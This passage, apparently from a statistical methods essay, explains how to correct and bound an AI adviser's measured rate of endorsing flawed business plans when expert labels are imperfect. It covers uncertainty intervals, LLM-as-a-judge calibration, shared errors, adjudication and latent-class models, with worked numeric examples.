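| 0.90 | 0.352 | 0.031 |
| 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.037 |
| 0.80 | 0.221 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | 0.086 | 0.071 |

Each further 0.05 drop in specificity lowers the corrected rate by more than the last. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 lowers it by 8 points, and going from 0.80 to 0.75 lowers it by another 13 or 14.

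For small errors, a mistake in the specificity changes the corrected rate by

(P(E = 1) − e1) / (P(L = 1) − (1 − Sp))

times its own size, which in the example is 0.30/0.24, or 1.25. Suppose the researchers gave the experts 100 other plans that they knew to be sound, and the experts flagged 15. That estimate of specificity has a standard error of 3.6 points, which adds 4.5 points of uncertainty to the corrected rate. The two sources combine as the root of the sum of squares, so the total standard error is about 5.8 points.

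Collecting more plans for the main study reduces only the first source of uncertainty. Even with unlimited study plans, the 100 sound ones would leave a 95% margin of error of almost 9 points. To reach a margin of 5 points, the researchers could use 5,000 study plans and about 520 sound ones, or 3,000 study plans and about 980 sound ones. Because it is hard to show that a plan has no defect, the sound plans may well take more work than the rest of the study.

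When only 10% of plans are flawed, the multiplier is 7.5 instead of 1.25. The same 100 sound plans then give a total standard error of about 30 points, which makes the corrected rate nearly useless.

A stricter panel reduces this uncertainty. If three independent experts must all call a plan flawed, their joint false-alarm rate is about 0.3%, so the error in estimating it is small. In the example with 400 flawed plans, the total standard error falls from 5.8 points to about 3.7, even though the panel flags fewer than half as many plans. The reduction is smaller if the experts share a prejudice.

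### From a standard error to an interval

The quickest way to get an interval is the delta method, which treats the correction formula as a straight line near the estimate. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 19% to 41% in the example. This interval is symmetric, so it doesn't reflect the formula's curve. If the experts had flagged 8 of the 100 sound plans instead of 15, the corrected rate would be 37%. If they had flagged 22, it would be 18%. Seven more flagged plans would therefore lower the estimate almost twice as much as seven fewer would raise it.

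The bootstrap avoids the straight-line assumption. It redraws the 1,000 study plans at random with replacement, separately does the same for the 100 sound plans, and recalculates the corrected rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Redrawing only the study plans would treat the specificity as known exactly.

Neither method is fully reliable when the quantity being estimated is small, as a much-criticised COVID-19 survey showed. In April 2020, researchers in Santa Clara County, California, found antibodies in 50 of 3,300 people. Their test had given 2 false positives in 401 blood samples from before the pandemic and had detected 103 of 122 confirmed cases. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the 1.5% positive rate to an infection rate of 1.2%.

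DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, simulated 100,000 surveys with those sample sizes and rates. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true infection rate in only about 90% of the surveys, whether they used the delta method or the bootstrap. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports that bootstrap coverage can also fall to about 90% at a higher infection rate, when 5% of people have had the disease.

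DiCiccio and colleagues recommend test inversion instead. For each possible value of the true rate, the researcher tests whether the data are compatible with it, and the interval consists of every value that passes. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. They also tried combining separate intervals for the three proportions. The combined interval always contained the true rate but was about 45% longer.

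For an endorsement rate, a simple version of test inversion keeps every value of e1 for which the average of (E − e1)(L − (1 − Sp)) is compatible with zero, allowing for the uncertainty in Sp. In the example, this gives an interval of about 15% to 39%, somewhat lower than the delta-method interval. The two methods differ more when only 10% of plans are flawed. The delta method gives −28% to 88%, while test inversion gives 0% to about 58%.

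A Bayesian model combines the study's counts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the specificity was before the study, to give a probability distribution for e1. The prior could be based on 15 false alarms in 100 sound plans. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend this approach because the final estimate then includes the uncertainty about the test. It also keeps every rate between 0 and 1. When there is little information about specificity, though, the result depends heavily on the prior, so researchers should also report the result under a different prior.

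### Impossible estimates

If the assumed specificity is below 0.73, the corrected rate in the example is negative, because the experts flagged only 162 of the 600 endorsed plans, or 27%. If errors are independent and the experts do better than chance, they flag endorsed sound plans at their usual false-alarm rate and endorsed flawed plans more often. Their false-alarm rate therefore can't exceed 27%, so a specificity below 0.73 is inconsistent with the data.

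Sampling error makes this limit approximate. The 95% interval for the 27% runs from about 23% to 31%, so an estimated specificity of 0.71 from a validation study wouldn't contradict the endorsement data. An estimate of 0.60 would, and it would mean that either the experts behaved differently in the validation study or their errors and the AI's are related. An AI that copies the panel's labels is an extreme case of related errors, and it produced the corrected rate of −38% earlier.

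Researchers handle impossible values in several ways. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2026) cut off any part of an interval outside 0 to 1. DiCiccio and colleagues restrict the estimates so that the share of positive tests can't be below the false-positive rate. A third option is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps both ends between 0 and 1 but doesn't work if the estimate is zero or negative.

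Reporting a slightly negative estimate as zero is reasonable if the paper also gives the original value. Anyone averaging several studies should use the original values. Some estimates are too low by chance and others too high, so raising only the negative ones to zero would make the average too high.

### Error rates from a different set of plans

Much of the recent work on reusing error rates measured on other items is about "LLM-as-a-judge" evaluation, in which one language model grades another's answers. People also grade a small calibration set, so that researchers can estimate the AI judge's error rates and correct its grades.

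Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Intervals for the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. Intervals that included the calibration error contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

They also varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set while keeping the judge's error rates fixed. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but methods that relied on how often a given grade was right became biased, because that frequency depends on how common correct answers are.

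The same is true of expert labels. Researchers can measure specificity in a pool with 40% flawed plans and use it in one with 10%, if it is the same in both. But they can't reuse the proportion of plans found to be flawed for each combination of label and AI answer, because that would give an estimate of 45% in the second pool instead of 30%.

The problem is harder when specificity differs between the pools. Suppose it is 85% on restaurant plans but 75% on software plans. If 10% of the software plans are flawed, and the AI's true endorsement rates are still 30% for flawed plans and 80% for sound ones, correcting with the restaurant specificity gives a rate of 60% for flawed software plans. A researcher might conclude that the AI endorses flawed software plans twice as often as flawed restaurant plans, when the true rate is 30% for both.

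Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a comparison between them less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the AI judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to only 1.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's.

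The interval was misleading because it allowed for chance variation in the calibration set but not for a difference between the models. Fiedler recommends checking for such a difference, but a shared correction can still be wrong after passing the check. On mathematics questions, the data were compatible with the judge being equally good on both models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

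This problem can arise when researchers compare two sets of plans, but not when two AIs advise on the same plans and the experts see neither AI's replies, because both AIs' rates then rely on the same labels. It also applies when an AI codes the replies, because that AI may misread one adviser's warm openings more often than another's blunt ones.

Researchers with error rates from several panels or sectors can estimate how much those rates vary. Gelman and Carpenter do this with a hierarchical model, which treats each laboratory's specificity as a draw from a wider distribution. For the Santa Clara survey, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened the interval from 0.7–1.8% to 0.3–2.4%, mostly by letting the test's accuracy vary between laboratories. In the plan example, if specificity typically varies by 3 points between sectors,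 the standard error rises from 5.8 to 6.9 points. Testing additional sound plans from other sectors wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

### Checking a random sample of the study's own plans

Checking a random sample of the study's own plans avoids the transfer problem. Suppose researchers check 200 of the 1,000 plans against the written list of defects and make no mistakes. They can use the results in at least three ways.

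| Use of the 200 checked plans | Standard error | Requires independent errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the endorsement rate from the checked plans alone | 5.1 points | No |
| Estimate specificity from the checked plans and apply the correction | 4.8 points | Yes |
| Estimate the share flawed for each combination of label and AI answer | 3.9 points | No |

For the third method, the researchers divide the 1,000 plans into the four cells of the two-by-two table. On average, the checks would show that 56% of the 162 endorsed plans labelled "flawed" are flawed, as are 7% of the 438 endorsed plans labelled "sound". That makes 90 + 30, or 120, flawed plans that the AI endorsed. Among the plans it didn't endorse, 92% of the 228 labelled "flawed" and 41% of the 172 labelled "sound" are flawed, which makes 280. The estimated endorsement rate for flawed plans is therefore 120/400, or 30%.

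This works even if the experts and the AI tend to miss the same flaws, because the checks measure the share of flawed plans separately in each cell. It also avoids the earlier weighting mistake, in which the probability of a flaw depended on the label but not on the AI's answer.

The method is close to prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines many imperfect labels with a few trusted ones. The basic form averages the imperfect labels, then corrects that average by the mean error found in the trusted sample. A refinement, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the imperfect labels get. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples the basic form is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect, and that the best version of PPI++ is more precise still. Their proof assumes that the trusted sample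 is a random part of the same pool.

They tested this on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with 414 to 494 choices for each pair of models. They used a random tenth of the choices for calibration. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points with PPI++. The AI judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46. The experts in the example are better, with a sum of 1.60, so the gap between the methods is smaller there.

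A poor judge may not be worth correcting. In the setting that Lee and colleagues analyse, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than about 85% of the time before its corrected grades can be more precise than the human grades alone. That threshold applies to estimating a share of correct answers, and it doesn't carry over exactly to e1. Their rule for dividing calibration items between correct and incorrect answers doesn't either. The formula for e1 doesn't use the experts' sensitivity, so all of its calibration plans should be sound.

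The biggest difference is that these studies use human labels as the truth. In an endorsement study, the human labels are the imperfect measurement, so they have to be checked against something more reliable than an ordinary expert.

### Adjudicating disputed plans

Many studies have two experts read each plan and send only disagreements to a senior adjudicator. In the example, two independent experts would disagree on 303 of the 1,000 plans. If the adjudicator settles them all correctly, the measured rate falls to 31.7%, because the only sound plans still labelled "flawed" are the 13 or 14 that both experts flagged.

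That result depends on the experts not sharing biases. If every expert again mistakes the same 5% of sound plans for flawed ones, both experts flag about 36 sound plans, the adjudicator sees none of them, and the measured rate is 34.4%. If the adjudicator also checked a random 50 of the 261 plans that both experts flagged, about seven would be sound, which would reveal the problem.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, turn this idea into an estimator. Disputed items have a high probability of adjudication and agreed items a lower one, but never zero. Each plan then gets the value

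g + (V/ρ)(A − g).

Here g is a model's predicted probability that the plan is flawed, V is 1 if the adjudicator read the plan and 0 otherwise, ρ is the probability that the plan is selected for adjudication, and A is the adjudicator's verdict, with 1 for "flawed". The corrected endorsement rate is the sum of the per-plan values over the endorsed plans, divided by their sum over all plans.

If nobody adjudicated a plan, its value is the prediction. Suppose both experts called a plan sound, the model gives it a 5% probability of being flawed, and it had a one-in-five chance of adjudication. If the adjudicator finds a flaw, the plan's value is 0.05 + 5 × 0.95, or 4.8. The value is above 1 because this plan also represents similar plans that the adjudicator didn't read. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor, but only if the researchers chose plans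 for adjudication at random, with probabilities they recorded. It doesn't work if someone simply sent the adjudicator any plans that looked odd.

Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data, where they measured how a characteristic of each item affected its true label. Treating a majority vote of two coders as the truth gave 95% intervals that never contained the right answer, because difficult items misled both coders. Their estimator's intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Its typical error was also 10–17% smaller than that of an estimator using only the adjudicated labels, except when the coders' labels contained almost no useful information. When the predictions were used without the correction, the intervals contained the right answer between 7% and 65% of the time.

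The adjudicator's mistakes remain in the estimate. When Chew and Williams had the adjudicator err 5% of the time, and more often on some kinds of items than others, the adjudicator's bias carried over into their estimates. A senior adviser who, like the panel, thinks the baker's street has enough bakeries would confirm the panel's mistake. Adjudication therefore helps most when the adjudicator does something the panel did not, such as comparing each forecast with the loan terms line by line.

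## When the experts and the AI miss the same flaws

The Gart–Buck and Staquet correction assumes that the AI endorses the flawed plans that experts missed as often as the ones they caught. This is implausible when flaws are hard to see, because a language model may well miss the same flaws that an experienced adviser misses.

Suppose the 1,000 plans, the expert labels and the true endorsement rates are the same as before, and only which flawed plans the AI endorses is different. It now endorses 90 of the 100 flawed plans that the experts missed and 30 of the 300 that they caught, so its true endorsement rate for flawed plans is still 120 of 400, or 30%.

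| | Truly flawed | Truly sound | Total | Endorsed by the AI | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "flawed" | 300 (30 endorsed) | 90 (72 endorsed) | 390 | 102 | 26.2% |
| Label "sound" | 100 (90 endorsed) | 510 (408 endorsed) | 610 | 498 | 81.6% |
| All plans | 400 (120 endorsed) | 600 (480 endorsed) | 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% |

The measured endorsement rate for flawed plans is 102/390, or 26.2%, about 4 points below the true rate of 30%. The correction gives (0.102 − 0.15 × 0.60)/0.24 = 0.05, which is 25 points too low. For sound plans, the matching formula gives 97% when the true rate is 80%, so the corrected figures make the AI look like an excellent adviser.

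A researcher with only the labels and the replies would have no reason to doubt those figures. An AI that really endorsed 5% of flawed plans and 97% of sound ones, with errors independent of the experts', would on average produce the same two-by-two table.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between AIs. The AI in the original table has the same true rates as this one, but its measured rate is 41.5% and its corrected rate is 30%. A company comparing these rates would pick the AI that shares the experts' blind spots. The measured gap is a safer basis for comparison when errors are independent, but it is also misleading here, at 30 points for the original AI and 55 for this one. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests only when one test's errors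 closely tracked the reference's and the other's did not.

### How errors come to be shared

Experts and the AI will both miss a flaw if the plan omits the information needed to notice it. For example, if the baker's plan leaves out the date when her loan falls due, neither can notice the shortfall. Obradović describes a close parallel in COVID-19 testing. PCR detects almost any amount of virus in a sample, so when it misses an infection, the swab probably picked up no virus. An antigen test on a swab from the same place will then usually miss the infection too.

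Researchers can avoid this problem by counting only defects that a reader could find in the text. The baker's plan would then count as sound, and nobody would have made a mistake. But the study could no longer show whether the AI asks about the repayment date, as a good adviser would.

Other flaws are in the text but hard to find. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates labelling errors by source. An item may be so ambiguous that it misleads every annotator, an annotator may lack some expertise, or an annotator may be tired that day. The paper reports evidence for each of these in a dataset where several people judged how pairs of sentences relate. An expert's tiredness doesn't affect the AI, so the resulting mistakes are independent of the AI's, but a confusing plan could mislead both.

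Polished writing may also lead the experts and the AI to miss the same flaws. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small study at one institution, found that fluent wording and citations could hide factual errors from people evaluating a language model's output. The experts read this kind of text when an owner has a chatbot write her plan. The study doesn't test whether such text also sways an AI adviser, though that is plausible.

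Experts may also see the AI's verdict before they give their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. They then scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The workers who saw suggestions weren't faster, and they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result.

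Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might resist suggestions better, but *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators' average agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they received its suggestions.

Even occasional copying can greatly distort the corrected rate. Suppose an expert adopts the verdict of the original AI, whose errors were independent of the expert's, on one plan in five, chosen at random, and judges the rest as before. The expert's sensitivity falls only from 75% to 74% and the specificity from 85% to 84%, so the copying would barely show in a check of the expert's accuracy. But the measured rate falls from 41.5% to 33.1%, and the corrected rate falls from 30% to 14.5%, even when the formula uses the new specificity.

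Consulting a different AI may not be much safer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models might make the problem worse.

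### How large the error is, and in which direction

The size of the error depends on two covariances. For flawed plans,

c1 = P(E = 1, L = 1 | F = 1) − e1·Se.

This is the share of flawed plans that the experts flag and the AI endorses, minus the share expected if the errors were independent. It is negative when the AI tends to endorse the flawed plans that the experts missed. In the reworked example it is 30/400 − 0.30 × 0.75, or −0.15. For sound plans,

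c0 = P(E = 1, L = 1 | F = 0) − e0·(1 − Sp),

which is zero here, because the AI endorses 80% of the sound plans whether or not the experts flagged them.

With the covariances included, the share of plans that are both flagged and endorsed becomes

P(E = 1, L = 1) = π(e1·Se + c1) + (1 − π)(e0·(1 − Sp) + c0).

The correction subtracts (1 − Sp)·P(E = 1) and divides by π(Se + Sp − 1), as before. The covariances remain, so

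corrected rate − e1 = [π·c1 + (1 − π)·c0] / [π(Se + Sp − 1)].

In the example this is −0.06/0.24, or −25 points. Dividing P(E = 1, L = 1) by P(L = 1) instead gives the error in the measured rate:

m1 − e1 = [π·c1 + (1 − π)·c0 + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)(e0 − e1)] / P(L = 1).

The last term in the numerator is the effect of false alarms. The measured rate is too low when the whole numerator is negative. In the example, the numerator is −0.06 + 0.045, or −0.015, and dividing by 0.39 gives about −4 points. The correction removes the effect of false alarms, which had offset most of the effect of shared errors.

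The next table varies how strongly the AI's endorsements concentrate on the missed flaws. Its true rate is 30% in every row.

| Endorsed, of 300 caught | Endorsed, of 100 missed | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 41.5% | 30.0% |
| 72 | 48 | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| 45 | 75 | 30.0% | 11.3% |
| 30 | 90 | 26.2% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 23.6% | 0.8% |

The correction already makes the estimate slightly less accurate in the second row, where the AI endorses 24% of the caught flaws and 48% of the missed ones. In the third row, the measured rate is exactly right because the two biases cancel.

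Storey and colleagues show the same effects in a constructed typhoid example. When blood culture and the new test make independent errors, comparing them gives the new test's correct sensitivity, 80%. The apparent sensitivity rises to 96% if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with typhoid. The formula gives the same answer. That correlation corresponds to a covariance of −0.08 between a positive culture and a miss by the new test. Dividing this by the culture's 50% sensitivity gives −0.16, so the apparent miss rate falls from 20% to 4%.

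With independent errors, the new test's apparent sensitivity against the less specific reference was only 51%. With errors correlated at 0.7 in both groups, it is 78.6%, very close to the truth. Applying the correction to that figure would give a sensitivity of 137%.

More elaborate methods don't necessarily help. Every correction that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated did poorly when the errors were related. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* shows that models that infer the true status from several tests also become more biased as the dependence they ignore grows.

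### Sound plans that the experts wrongly reject

Experts can also be wrong where the AI is right. Suppose the baker wants to sell bread by subscription from a van instead of a shop. Advisers who have spent their careers in shops may call the plan flawed because it is unfamiliar. An AI trained on accounts of many kinds of business may endorse it, which is good advice if the plan is sound.

If the AI in the original table instead endorses all 90 of the sound plans that the experts wrongly flagged and 390 of the other 510, it still endorses 80% of sound plans, but c0 becomes +0.03. The measured rate rises to 180/390, or 46.2%. The correction lowers it to 37.5%, which is still too high because the correction assumes that the AI endorses false alarms at the same rate as other sound plans, when it endorsed all of them.

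Experts and the AI could instead share a mistaken belief that leads them to reject sound plans, such as that a street with several bakeries can't support another. If the AI endorses only 36 of the 90 false alarms and 444 of the other 510 sound plans, c0 is −0.06, the measured rate is 32.3% and the corrected rate is 15%.

Mistakes about sound plans matter more when flaws are rare. In the corrected-rate formula, the effect of c1 doesn't depend on π, but the effect of c0 is multiplied by (1 − π)/π. That factor is 1.5 when 40% of plans are flawed and 9 when 10% are. If the AI endorses every unconventional sound plan that the experts reject, and only 100 of the 1,000 plans are flawed, the corrected rate is 75% instead of 30%. The measured rate is also 75%, so agreement between the two rates isn't evidence that either is right.

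A real set of plans probably contains both kinds of dependence. If the AI endorses 90 of the 100 flawed plans that experts labeled sound, and all 90 of the sound plans they labeled flawed, the measured rate is 30.8%, which is almost exactly the true rate, but the corrected rate is 12.5%.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

If the experts' error rates are known, the data limit e1 even when nothing is known about how the experts' errors depend on the AI's. Obradović works out these limits for medical tests, and simple counting gives them for the reworked example.

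The experts' error rates imply that the 390 plans labelled "flawed" consist of 300 flawed plans and 90 sound ones. The AI endorsed 102 of the 390. At most 90 of those 102 were sound, so between 12 and 102 were flawed. The 610 plans labelled "sound" consist of 100 flawed plans and 510 sound ones. The AI endorsed 498 of the 610. All 498 could be sound, or up to 100 could be flawed. In total, the AI endorsed between 12 and 202 of the 400 flawed plans, so e1 is between 3% and 51%. The same steps give 18% to 66% for the original table.

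In general, the lower bound is

[max(0, P(E = 1, L = 1) − (1 − π)(1 − Sp)) + max(0, P(E = 1, L = 0) − (1 − π)Sp)] / π,

and the upper bound is

[min(P(E = 1, L = 1), π·Se) + min(P(E = 1, L = 0), π(1 − Se))] / π.

Obradović proves that these bounds are "sharp", meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data, so narrowing them requires further assumptions or different data.

Both ranges are 48 points wide because the experts made 190 mistakes, any of which could involve a plan the AI endorsed, and 190/400 is 48%. Missed flaws therefore matter as much as false alarms here, although they do not affect the correction when errors are independent. With the original AI and three experts who err independently of one another, a majority vote gives a range of 23% to 48%, while a unanimity rule, which misses more than half of the flaws, gives 13% to 71%. With a single expert and only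 100 flawed plans in the 1,000, the range is 0% to 100%.

Because the AI endorsed 600 plans in total, e1 also determines e0. In the reworked example, if e1 is 3%, e0 must be 98%, and if e1 is 51%, e0 must be 66%. The AI therefore endorses sound plans at least 16 points more often than flawed ones, whatever the dependence. The original table doesn't support even that conclusion, because at its upper bound the AI endorses 66% of flawed plans and 56% of sound ones.

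All these ranges assume that researchers know the error rates exactly. If they know only that the specificity is between 80% and 90%, they must combine the ranges for every value in between, which gives 0% to 55% in the reworked example. Sampling error widens the range further.

Researchers can narrow the range by making an assumption about how the AI's errors depend on the experts' errors. Obradović defines a "tendency to wrongly agree", in which the new test is at least as likely to repeat a mistake in the reference as to avoid it. Under this assumption, the AI endorses at least 50 of the 100 flawed plans that the experts missed. The lower bound in the reworked example then rises from 3% to 16%, because the AI must have endorsed at least 62 flawed plans instead of 12. The upper bound stays at 51%.

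The assumption needs a reason, such as two tests using the same swab. It is false in the original table, where the AI endorsed only 30 of the 100 missed flaws. Assuming it anyway would give a lower bound of 30.5%, slightly above the true rate of 30%.

A weaker assumption is that neither covariance is positive. The formula then gives a corrected rate no higher than the true rate, so the 5% in the reworked example is a lower bound for e1, which lies between 5% and 51%. If the AI is right about many of the unconventional plans that experts reject, c0 is positive and the corrected rate may be too high.

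### The COVID-19 antigen test

Obradović's bounds were much narrower for the antigen test. He applied the method to the maker's study and to an independent study at a community testing site, assuming that PCR catches 90% of infections and never gives a false positive.

| Sample | People | PCR positive | Of those, antigen negative | PCR negative but antigen positive | Apparent miss rate | Bounds on true miss rate |
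|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's study, with symptoms | 460 | 117 | 18 | 5 | 15.4% | 20.0–23.9% |
| Independent study, with symptoms | 929 | 243 | 44 | 2 | 18.1% | 25.6–26.3% |
| Independent study, no symptoms | 877 | 48 | 15 | 5 | 31.3% | 33.1–38.1% |

In the maker's study, 117 positive PCR tests imply 130 infections, so PCR missed 13. The antigen test missed 18 of the infections that PCR found. Only 5 people with a negative PCR result had a positive antigen result, so the antigen test could have caught at most 5 of the 13 infections that PCR missed. It therefore missed 8 to 13 of those, for a total of 26 to 31 misses, or 20% to 23.9% of the 130 infections.

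If the two tests' errors were independent, the antigen test would have caught about 11 of the 13 infections that PCR missed, but it caught at most 5. The published pair of figures, a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 98.5%, lies outside Obradović's 95% confidence set, which allows for sampling error. Before authorising such tests for emergency use, the FDA had asked for an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%, which is the top of his range for the maker's data.

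The tendency to wrongly agree doesn't raise the lower bound in the maker's study, where the counts already imply that the antigen test missed at least 8 of the 13. For people without symptoms, it raises the lower bound from 28.8% to 33.1%.

The plan example lacks two advantages of the PCR example. PCR's perfect specificity means that every positive result belongs to an infected person, whereas the experts labelled 90 sound plans as flawed. Very few people had a positive antigen test after a negative PCR, but the AI declined to endorse 112 of the plans labelled "sound". That is enough to include all 100 flawed plans that the experts missed, so the counts don't show whether the AI caught any of them.

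### Why unanimous panels pick out blatant flaws

When errors were independent, requiring three experts to agree that a plan was flawed almost removed the bias in m1. But flaws that all three experts notice tend to be obvious, and an AI is likely to notice them too.

Suppose again that half of the flawed plans contain an arithmetic error and half rest on a misjudged market. Each expert catches 95% of the arithmetic errors and 55% of the misjudged markets. The AI endorses 10% of the plans with arithmetic errors and 50% of those with misjudged markets, so its true endorsement rate for flawed plans is still 30%. Among plans with the same kind of flaw, the experts' and the AI's errors are all independent of one another.

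| Who must say "flawed" | Flawed plans caught | Share with arithmetic errors | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 382 | 52% | 48.3% | 28.4% |
| A single expert | 300 | 63% | 37.4% | 23.3% |
| At least two of three | 314 | 63% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| All three | 205 | 84% | 17.1% | 16.4% |

Although the unanimous panel's labels are almost all correct, its measured rate is only 17%, which describes how often the AI endorses plans with blatant flaws. Correcting for false alarms barely changes this rate, because the panel raises almost none. The most lenient rule gives the worst measured rate but the best corrected one, because it catches nearly all the flawed plans of both kinds. However, the panel wrongly flags 39% of sound plans under this rule, so the corrected rate depends heavily on how well researchers estimate that share.

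Agreement is also weak evidence when the people agreeing share a bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study a procedure in which reviewers judge, one after another, whether an existing label is right. They prove that if a shared bias favours a wrong label more strongly than the evidence counts against it, a method that treats the reviews as independent will assign that label a probability that approaches 1 as reviews accumulate.

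A method that allows for shared bias leaves some uncertainty about whether a label is right. Suppose that 77% of "flawed" labels are right, that reviewers have a 20% chance of sharing a bias on any plan, and that biased reviewers approve a wrong label as often as unbiased reviewers approve a right one. If approvals keep arriving at that rate, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a 93% probability that the label is right, however many more reviewers the researchers ask.

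Seeing the same AI suggestions can produce this kind of agreement. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five annotators when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the interface had already highlighted those labels. A researcher who took unanimity as a sign of quality would have preferred the annotations made with the highlights.

### Blinding and varied expertise

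Medical researchers call it "incorporation bias" when the result of the test under evaluation helps determine the reference standard. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) state in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that expert panels must therefore be blinded to that result.

Blinding a diagnostic panel to the test being evaluated can make its diagnoses less accurate. In *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, Taylor, Mallett and colleagues (2014) planned to compare two kinds of bowel scan in 334 patients. No single test can settle whether someone has Crohn's disease in the small bowel, so panels would decide from everything known about the patient after six months. Panels might rely too much on the scans if they saw them, but might get the diagnosis wrong without them.

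Taylor and colleagues let the panels see the scans under evaluation. They considered having each panel decide first without the scans and then again with them, but judged this impractical for so many patients. Instead, each panel recorded its members' expertise, whether the verdict was unanimous, and whether each test result was clear or doubtful. If panels kept favoring a doubtful scan over a clear result from another test, that would suggest incorporation bias. The trial's leaders planned to look for such patterns in the first 50 patients.

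An AI's reply contains no new facts about the baker's business, so experts lose less by not seeing it, though reading it might help them notice a defect they overlooked. Labeling in two stages is also easier with plans than with patients. Each expert records a label, then reads the AI's reply and may record a second label. The study's rates come from the first labels, and an adjudicator reviews every plan whose label changed, along with a random sample of the others. Experts also need to work without other chatbots, whose errors may resemble those of the AI in the study.

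When nobody can see a flaw in the text, blinding doesn't help, and the experts need documents that the AI doesn't receive, such as the baker's loan agreement. To reduce the influence of polished writing, someone could put each plan's figures into a standard table before the experts judge the plan. If a language model prepares the table, a person needs to check it against the plan, or the model's oversights will end up in the labels.

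Varied expertise helps when the experts tend to miss different flaws. Suppose two experts read each plan, and it is labeled flawed if either of them says so. If both catch 95% of arithmetic errors and 55% of misjudged markets, the corrected rate is 26.8%. If a market specialist who catches 55% of arithmetic errors and 95% of misjudged markets replaces one of them, the pair catches 98% of both kinds of flaw. Its misses then no longer depend on the kind of flaw, and the corrected rate is exactly 30%. Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about repeated reviews. When further reviewers can't tell a correct label from a shared mistake, asking someone to label the item from scratch can help if the bias affects reviewing and labeling differently.

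Researchers can test for dependence by thoroughly checking a random sample of the study's plans. Among 200 plans from the reworked example, a careful check would find about 80 flawed ones. The experts would have missed about 20 of these, and the AI would have endorsed 18 of the 20, compared with 6 of the 60 that the experts caught. That difference is far too large to be chance. Researchers can use the same 200 plans for the cell-by-cell estimate, which doesn't assume that the errors are independent. But if the check relies only on the text that the experts and the AI read, it will also miss the baker's unstated repayment date.

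## Estimating the rate without any trusted labels

Latent-class models don't need the trustworthy information that every correction so far has required, such as the experts' false-alarm rate or a sample of thoroughly checked plans. They treat each plan's true status as an unobserved, or latent, variable and infer it from how often several raters agree. The AI can be one of the raters, since declining to endorse a plan amounts to calling it flawed. The model then estimates the AI's endorsement rate on flawed plans, e1, among other quantities.

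### Two experts and the AI

With one expert and the AI, the data form a two-by-two table. Three of its four frequencies are free, because the fourth follows from the total. Five quantities are unknown (π, Se, Sp, e1 and e0), so many different sets of values fit the same table. A second expert doubles the number of cells to eight, giving seven free frequencies, and adds two error rates, giving seven unknowns.

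Suppose a second expert with the same error rates reads the 1,000 plans, 400 of which are flawed, and all three raters' errors are independent. On average, the study would collect these counts.

| | AI endorses | AI does not endorse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts say "flawed" | 78 | 160 | 238 |
| Only the first says "flawed" | 84 | 68 | 152 |
| Only the second says "flawed" | 84 | 68 | 152 |
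| Neither says "flawed" | 354 | 104 | 458 |

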